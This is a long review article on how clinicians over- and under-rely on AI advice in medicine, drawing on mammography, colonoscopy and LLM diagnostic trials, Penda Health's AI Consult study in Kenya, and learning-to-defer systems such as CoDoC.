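| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

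Clinicians can also over-rely on software when it gives no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes *commission errors*, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. A physician makes a commission error if she calls the catheter team because a program labels a healthy man's ECG as a heart attack. Overlooking a real heart attack because the program flags nothing is an omission error.

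The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, so it doesn't show whether the clinician had a good reason to accept or reject the advice. A physician who accepts everything from a program that is right 95% of the time will appear to rely on it appropriately in 95 cases out of 100. Researchers have to look at the other five cases, or plant errors, to find out whether she can recognise bad advice.

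### Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

Suppose a physician's first impression differs from a program's advice in 100 cases. The program is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. She does not know which are which, so she rejects the advice when she doubts it strongly enough.

| When she rejects advice | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
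| Only when her doubt is strong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| When her doubt is moderate | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Whenever she has any doubt | 2 | 56 | 58 |

As the doctor becomes more suspicious, she accepts less wrong advice but rejects more right advice. Rejecting advice only on strong doubt gives the fewest errors overall, but it may not be the best policy. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the harm scores for the three rows are 128, 94 and 76, so rejecting advice at the slightest doubt does the least harm.

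She can reduce one error without increasing the other only if she gets better at telling right advice from wrong. For example, a repeat blood test might reveal 7 more of the program's errors without casting doubt on its correct answers. She would then accept only 5 pieces of wrong advice and still reject only 8 pieces of right advice. A general warning to be careful gives her no such information, so it can only move her to another row of the table, where one error is lower and the other is higher. A remedy for over-reliance therefore has to be tested on right advice as well as wrong advice.

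### What wrong advice does to clinicians

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

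Real systems make far fewer errors than this one did, and no patient depended on the ratings. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect, though, because radiologists who often see errors have more reason to be suspicious.

The same review reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead a reader as much as a wrong one.

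People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment covered by the review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital that replaces the AI with a senior colleague's opinion therefore still has this problem.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

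According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. The protocol also put the cases in random order so that nobody could guess where the errors were. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
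|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group also had good advice on three cases, so the loss on the other three was probably larger than these averages.

The result shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice, but over-reliance may not explain all of the difference. If physicians score 75% without help and 90% with correct advice, a physician who spots every planted error and uses her own judgement would still score 15 points lower on those cases than a colleague who received correct advice. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the difference came from accepting wrong advice and how much from not having correct advice.

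*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which participants were far less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. The same review notes that people defer to software more when its output is hard to check. This may help explain why advice from language models is risky in difficult cases. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much reasoning as reaching one.

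Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes who had received the chatbot's help. They did barely better than chance, and took this as evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But doctors who ignored good suggestions would also have written the same notes as everyone else, so the result is evidence only against widespread copying. It does not show that doctors relied on the chatbot appropriately.

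### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest trial of a language model as an adviser in primary care found more signs of under-reliance than of over-reliance. It took place in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often have no senior colleague to ask.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, GPT-4o reviews the record so far. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow means a minor concern and red means a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice.

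In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 entered the main analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure.

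Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and each clinic had only a few officers. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If the clinics that supplied more of the AI patients also had higher failure rates for other reasons, the tool would look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

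| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) |

In this example, patients do better with AI in each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model allowed each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. It also prevented an officer with very many patients from dominating the result, as can happen when every patient counts equally.

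The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that the tool works, because its interval includes 1. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### What happened to the red alerts

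Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 918 of them (91.8%) definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in 284 cases (28.4%).

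These totals give a minimum for under-reliance. The experts considered 716 decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 full acceptances, at least 521 involved advice that the officer followed only partly or not at all. At most 82 of those 521 concerned advice that the experts had not rated safe and appropriate. So in at least 439 of the 1,000 alerts, an officer did not fully follow good advice and the experts considered this unjustified.

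The officers may have had reasons they did not write down. For example, leaving out a blood test that a patient cannot afford is sensible but looks careless in the record. The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often a green signal reassured an officer who had made a mistake.

Penda knew about the problem before the trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that officers had to open themselves. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical. The new version ran automatically and showed red alerts as pop-ups that the officer had to acknowledge. But people who see frequent alerts learn to dismiss them. At one point, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. In early tests, the software also raised red alerts over missing details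 in the patient's history. Penda relaxed those criteria because meeting them would have required officers to change their note-taking too drastically.

A stricter program flags more mistakes, but it may prevent fewer of them if officers stop reading its alerts.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues had reported encouraging results for the same tool. In a quality-improvement study that was not a randomised trial, they compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. In the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

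The two studies are compatible. The trial also found better records when the officer had the tool, and experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate. Patients in the earlier study did not clearly benefit either. When staff telephoned them, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

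One reason is that most of the errors did not stop patients from recovering. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that treatment errors occurred in about 55 of every 100 visits without the tool and about 48 with it. Yet only about 4 in 100 patients were not feeling better. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, counts as an error, but many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

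The remaining benefit can easily be too small for a trial to detect. Seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits is about 70 fewer per 1,000. If one such error in 50 leads to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a reduction of ten failures per 1,000.

The reviewers also judged what clinicians wrote. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes and lets them copy suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

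Follow-up longer than 14 days might reveal more benefits, since treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. But the trial gives little reason to expect fewer strokes. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, and started treatment in 17% of those newly diagnosed, compared with 24%. Both differences favoured the officers without the tool, though neither was statistically significant.

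AI Consult may still be worth using. It cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by an estimated 15 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. None of the 33 serious adverse events appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The main reasons to use it for now are better records and cheaper prescriptions, since nobody has shown that patients recover more often when clinicians use it.

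### Can clinicians lose skills by using AI?

A clinician who always has help may do worse when she has to work without it. This is known as *deskilling*, and much of the evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

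Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

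The study cannot establish that the AI caused the drop. Nobody assigned doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69), but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063.

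If AI was the cause, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to a program that marks suspicious spots. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. The distinction matters because a lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

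Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) |
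|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the odds ratio near 1 suggests that they did not keep any of this gain afterwards. They may appear to have kept part of it because their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so the doctors could expect to find more polyps anyway. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

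The Norwegian study found neither learning nor deskilling, but it does not refute the Polish one. It left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss. It also removed the AI completely, while the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes a more positive view. Together, these studies justify checking from time to time how well doctors perform without AI, but not telling patients that AI makes doctors worse.

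### Warning cues

A general disclaimer, the simplest measure against over-reliance, failed in a randomised trial with 186 medical students (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 2026). This is not surprising, since the disclaimer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

A warning about the specific case has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a cue showing how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The cue also gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average assessment by three language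 models from different families. Physicians with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that a cue can help when half of the advice is wrong, but in practice far less of the advice should be wrong. A cue might, for example, raise scores by 20 points when the advice is wrong but lower them by 5 points when it is right, because it makes physicians doubt all advice a little. With equal numbers of each case, the average score would rise by 7.5 points. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, it would fall by almost 4 points. The real cue may not have this drawback, since a green light could also encourage physicians to accept good advice. To find out, we would need separate results for right and wrong advice.

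The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. People inserted these errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong by itself, perhaps because the patient has an unusual form of a disease, the other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light, which would make over-reliance worse. A trial with naturally occurring errors would test this.

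### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help clinicians check AI advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

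| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

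The ranges show how the rate varied depending on whether the explanation itself was correct. "Followed" means that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the first one when GPT-4 gave a list.

Radiologists did best when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them recognise GPT-4's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better than that group because they followed right diagnoses slightly more often and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained in one analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. It disappeared in another that included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this also removed the cases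 in which the format could matter most.

The radiologists do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely either. When the AI's diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if the reasoning was incorrect. They may have judged the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

Radiologists given the list of five diagnoses did badly when the advice was wrong, possibly because the list looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth. But the experiment had only 20 patients, and GPT-4 made different errors in each format, with four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group and seven in the list group. A few especially convincing errors could account for much of the difference. The experiment is a reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning to a list, but it does not show that explanations protect clinicians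 from wrong advice.

### Judging first, and training

A clinician who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. This should reduce over-reliance, but it may increase under-reliance, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software whose suggestions clearly helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but barely helped those who had. Similarly, physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's assessment first.

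Neither finding shows how well judging first protects against wrong advice. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the order and plant errors in the same trial. Judging first might also preserve skills, since the clinician would practise on every case, but the colonoscopy studies did not test this. No one has yet tested whether Haselager and colleagues' reflection machine, which questions a physician about her decision, reduces over-reliance. Until there are better data, judging first makes most sense where wrong advice is especially dangerous and the clinician is good at the task without help.

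Training has not been shown to prevent over-reliance. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. They might have done worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In Kenya, Penda wanted to persuade officers to use the tool more. Korom and colleagues report that the tool's effect grew after Penda began to promote it actively. Penda was also still improving the software during the first weeks, so the promotion may not explain all of the growth. During the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them, which would be the opposite of deskilling. They may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts. Penda could test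 these explanations by switching the tool off for a few weeks and having physicians who do not know about the change observe the consultations.

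## Choosing which cases the AI decides

A clinician who receives AI advice has to work out when it is wrong, and the trials show how hard that is. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by dividing the work, so that clinician and AI no longer both judge everything. Breast screening shows three ways to do it:

| Arrangement | Example | Does a clinician see every scan? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI clears some cases alone | Women with the lowest scores get a normal result without a human reading | No |
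| The AI sets how much human reading a case gets | One radiologist reads low-scoring scans, and two read high-scoring ones | Yes |
| Clinician and AI handle different steps | A program takes the woman's history, and a radiologist reads the scan | Yes, but nobody repeats the program's step |

Dividing the steps of a case between a physician and an AI makes sense when each is clearly better at a different step. Nobody then has to weigh two opinions on the same question, but errors in earlier steps can cause errors in later ones. Suppose a program takes 95% of histories correctly, and a physician then makes the right diagnosis for 90% of patients with a correct history and 40% of those with an incorrect one. She is right about 87.5% of all patients, so the incorrect histories lower her accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. She could avoid that loss by taking every history again, but then the program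 would save her no time.

### When to clear a scan without reading it

Suppose a program estimates that a mammogram has a probability *p* of showing cancer. If there is a cancer, a radiologist would find it with probability *s*, and missing it causes a loss of *L*. Having her read the scan prevents an expected loss of p·s·L, because reading helps only if she finds the cancer.

Reading also has costs. The radiologist's time costs *c*. She raises a false alarm for a share *f* of healthy women, and each false alarm costs *R* in further tests and worry. A hospital should clear the scan without reading it when

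p·s·L < c + (1 − p)·f·R.

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

p < (c + f·R) / (s·L + f·R).

With the illustrative values s = 0.8, L = $10,000, c = $5, f = 0.03 and R = $200, the threshold is 11/8,006, or about 0.0014, which is one cancer in roughly 730 scans.

| Probability of cancer | Loss that reading prevents | Cost of reading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $4 | $11 | Clear |
| 0.001 | $8 | $11 | Clear |
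| 0.003 | $24 | $11 | Read |
| 0.006 | $48 | $11 | Read |

False alarms make up more than half of the cost of reading. On these figures, reading scans with a probability below about 0.00075 would do more harm than good even if radiologists worked for free.

The hospital has to measure *s* on low-scoring scans, because a cancer that the program misses may also be hard for a person to see. If radiologists would find only 40% of these cancers, the threshold doubles to about 0.0027.

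The rule also depends on the program's probabilities being right. Suppose the program gives each of 10,000 scans a 0.001 probability of cancer, and the hospital clears them all. The hospital expects to miss 8 cancers that radiologists would have found, and to make a net gain of about $30,000. If the true probability is 0.003, it misses 24 such cancers and has a net loss of about $130,000.

Overestimating the probability of cancer costs less than underestimating it. If the program gives 10,000 scans a probability of 0.003 when the true probability is 0.001, radiologists read them all unnecessarily, at a net cost of about $30,000. A hospital that fears a threefold underestimate should therefore lower its threshold to about 0.0005 and have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. In a sample of 10,000, they would find about 8 cancers if the program is right and 24 if it underestimates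 the risk threefold. In a sample of 500, they would probably find one or none in either case, and so learn very little about the program's accuracy.

### Learning to defer

A hospital rarely knows all these quantities in advance, but a system can learn from past cases when to hand a case to a doctor. Researchers call this *learning to defer*, and Campagner and colleagues credit early work on it to Madras and colleagues.

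The choice to pass a case to the clinician should depend on whether the clinician would do better, but a simple version passes on every case about which the AI is unsure. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right about a patient and the clinician has a 60% chance, the AI should keep the case despite its uncertainty. If the AI has a 95% chance and the clinician 99%, accuracy alone favours the clinician.

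Uncertainty is still useful information for a deferral system. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added uncertainty to an existing deferral method and tested the result on chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. The new method referred 36% of patients to doctors, compared with 69% for the old one. Both reached the same F1 score, a measure that combines the share of sick patients found with the share of positive results that are right.

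The best-known method in medicine is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which a team mostly from Google and Google DeepMind published in Nature Medicine in 2023. An earlier version of the paper, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, explains how it works:

1. The hospital collects past cases. For each one it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the truth, such as a biopsy result. CoDoC doesn't need the images and leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged.
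2. Someone chooses the score above which the AI calls a case positive, and decides how much finding disease matters relative to avoiding false alarms.
3. CoDoC estimates how well the AI and the clinicians do at each score. It smooths these estimates, so that cases with similar scores inform one another.
4. It marks the range of scores in which the clinicians do better, and the developers check this range on separate cases.
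5. When a new patient's score falls in that range, clinicians judge the case without the AI's output. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

The smoothing matters when a hospital has few cases of disease. If no past patient scored between 0.30 and 0.38, ranges starting at 0.30 and at 0.38 fit the old data equally well, but the choice between them may change which future cases the AI decides.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. In the UK, two radiologists read each scan, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. When CoDoC passed only the cases it deferred to this system, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% when human readers assessed every scan. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan, so roughly two thirds of the scans would have had no human reader.

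The American results look more dramatic but are based on fewer cancers. In one dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so that sensitivity means CoDoC detected 29 of 30, and missing one more would have lowered it by more than three points.

For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, Dvijotham and colleagues combined CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the two best programs, they fitted CoDoC to the test answers themselves and let it defer to radiologists on up to ten separate ranges of scores, but this still improved almost nothing. When a program does at least as well as the radiologists at nearly every score, there is no range worth handing over to them. Any hospital with suitable records can run the same check before it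 pays for a deferral system.

All of these results come from old records, and no patient's care depended on them. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". Later work extended the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring.

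### Helping radiologists or replacing them case by case

Deferral gives up the chance that a clinician who sees the AI's answer will do better than either alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing an AI's predictions affects radiologists' accuracy. In the study, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The study compared their judgments with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

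The AI, an image classifier from 2019, had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it.) But seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' judgements.

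Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing average to two errors. First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. AI evidence that would by itself multiply the odds of disease by ten multiplied the radiologists' odds by only an estimated 1.8. Second, radiologists double-counted evidence they shared with the AI, like the physician in Amin and colleagues' model. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. A radiologist who has already taken account of a shadow may treat a 30% prediction based on that shadow as new evidence.

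They then calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction should decide at each level of that prediction. As in the rule for clearing scans, the best option is the one with the lowest total cost of errors and human time. For most cases this was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction if radiologists correctly combined it with their own assessment.

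Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion in a fact-checking experiment. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest captured almost all the benefit. Also showing people the AI's prediction added a negligible amount.

The radiology experiment also points to another division of roles, in which the radiologist reads the X-ray and a formula combines her estimate with the AI's. Such a formula reached an AUC of 0.88, better than the AI alone. But a radiologist must still read every case, and one who knows the formula will discount her estimate might exaggerate it. Agarwal and colleagues left that problem for future research.

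These findings are strong evidence against giving every radiologist this AI's predictions for every case. They are weaker evidence about other tools, because the classifier is old, the main analysis covers only two kinds of abnormality, and the study measured accuracy as agreement with five experts. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which ones, so a hospital can't rely on seniority to choose who should use it.

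### What the breast-screening trials tested

In one group of the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The program scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 had a second reader. It also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. A human therefore saw every scan in both groups.

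*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

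| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could easily explain this difference, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

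Screening with AI had higher sensitivity, meaning it found a larger share of all known cancers, but most of the extra cancers it found would not have surfaced within two years. For every 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up could show how many belong to each group. The trial also used AI both to sort the scans and to mark them, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

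Other studies gave the AI different roles:

| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers found, with AI compared with without | Did a human see every scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaces one of two readers | Ratio 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | Yes |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaces both readers | Ratio 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | Yes, during the study |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supports a single reader | 5.70 and 5.01 per 1,000 | Yes |
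| National programme, Denmark | Supports the usual readers | 8.2 and 7.0 per 1,000 | Yes |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supports the usual readers | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | Yes |

The Danish and German figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and neither study was a randomised trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

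No woman in any of these studies got a normal result from a scan that only AI had read. ScreenTrustCAD's result for AI alone comes closest to testing this, but two radiologists also read every scan. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, they did not see the AI's results, and scans that either they or the AI flagged as suspicious went to a consensus conference. The result for AI alone therefore estimates what would have happened without the two radiologists.

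### Could the MASAI cut-off clear scans?

The clearing rule gives a rough estimate of what would happen if a screening programme stopped reading scans that score 1 to 9. About 90% of the scans in MASAI went to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found in Norway, and a lower score to the other 12.9%.

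If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the 900 or so scans with lower scores contain about 0.65 of them. Reading those scans costs about $9,900 on the earlier figures. If a missed cancer costs $10,000, reading them prevents a loss of about $6,500, so the programme should clear them all without reading them. At $20,000 per missed cancer, the prevented loss rises to about $13,000, and the programme should keep reading them.

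A software update can reverse the answer again. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would leave about half as many cancers with lower scores. If the same share of women still scored below 10, clearing would be right even at $20,000. This calculation shouldn't be the basis for a policy, because it mixes data from two countries and treats a score of 9 like a score of 1. A programme that wanted to clear scans would start with the lowest scores and would have to recheck its threshold after every update.

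### An easy scan from an unusual patient

A program estimates a 0.0004 probability of cancer from a 47-year-old woman's mammogram. This is well below the threshold, so the case appears easy. But she felt a new lump last week, and the program's estimate is based only on the image.

If a lump like hers makes cancer 20 times as likely as in other women with the same scan, her probability of cancer is 0.008, and a radiologist's reading prevents an expected loss of $64 at a cost of $11. But a radiologist who doesn't know about the lump may see the same normal-looking tissue, so she also needs someone to examine her.

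Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict well which evenings a man goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can do better. CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so it would not treat this woman as an exception. If the score were confident, her scan would not go to the clinicians who might have asked about the lump.

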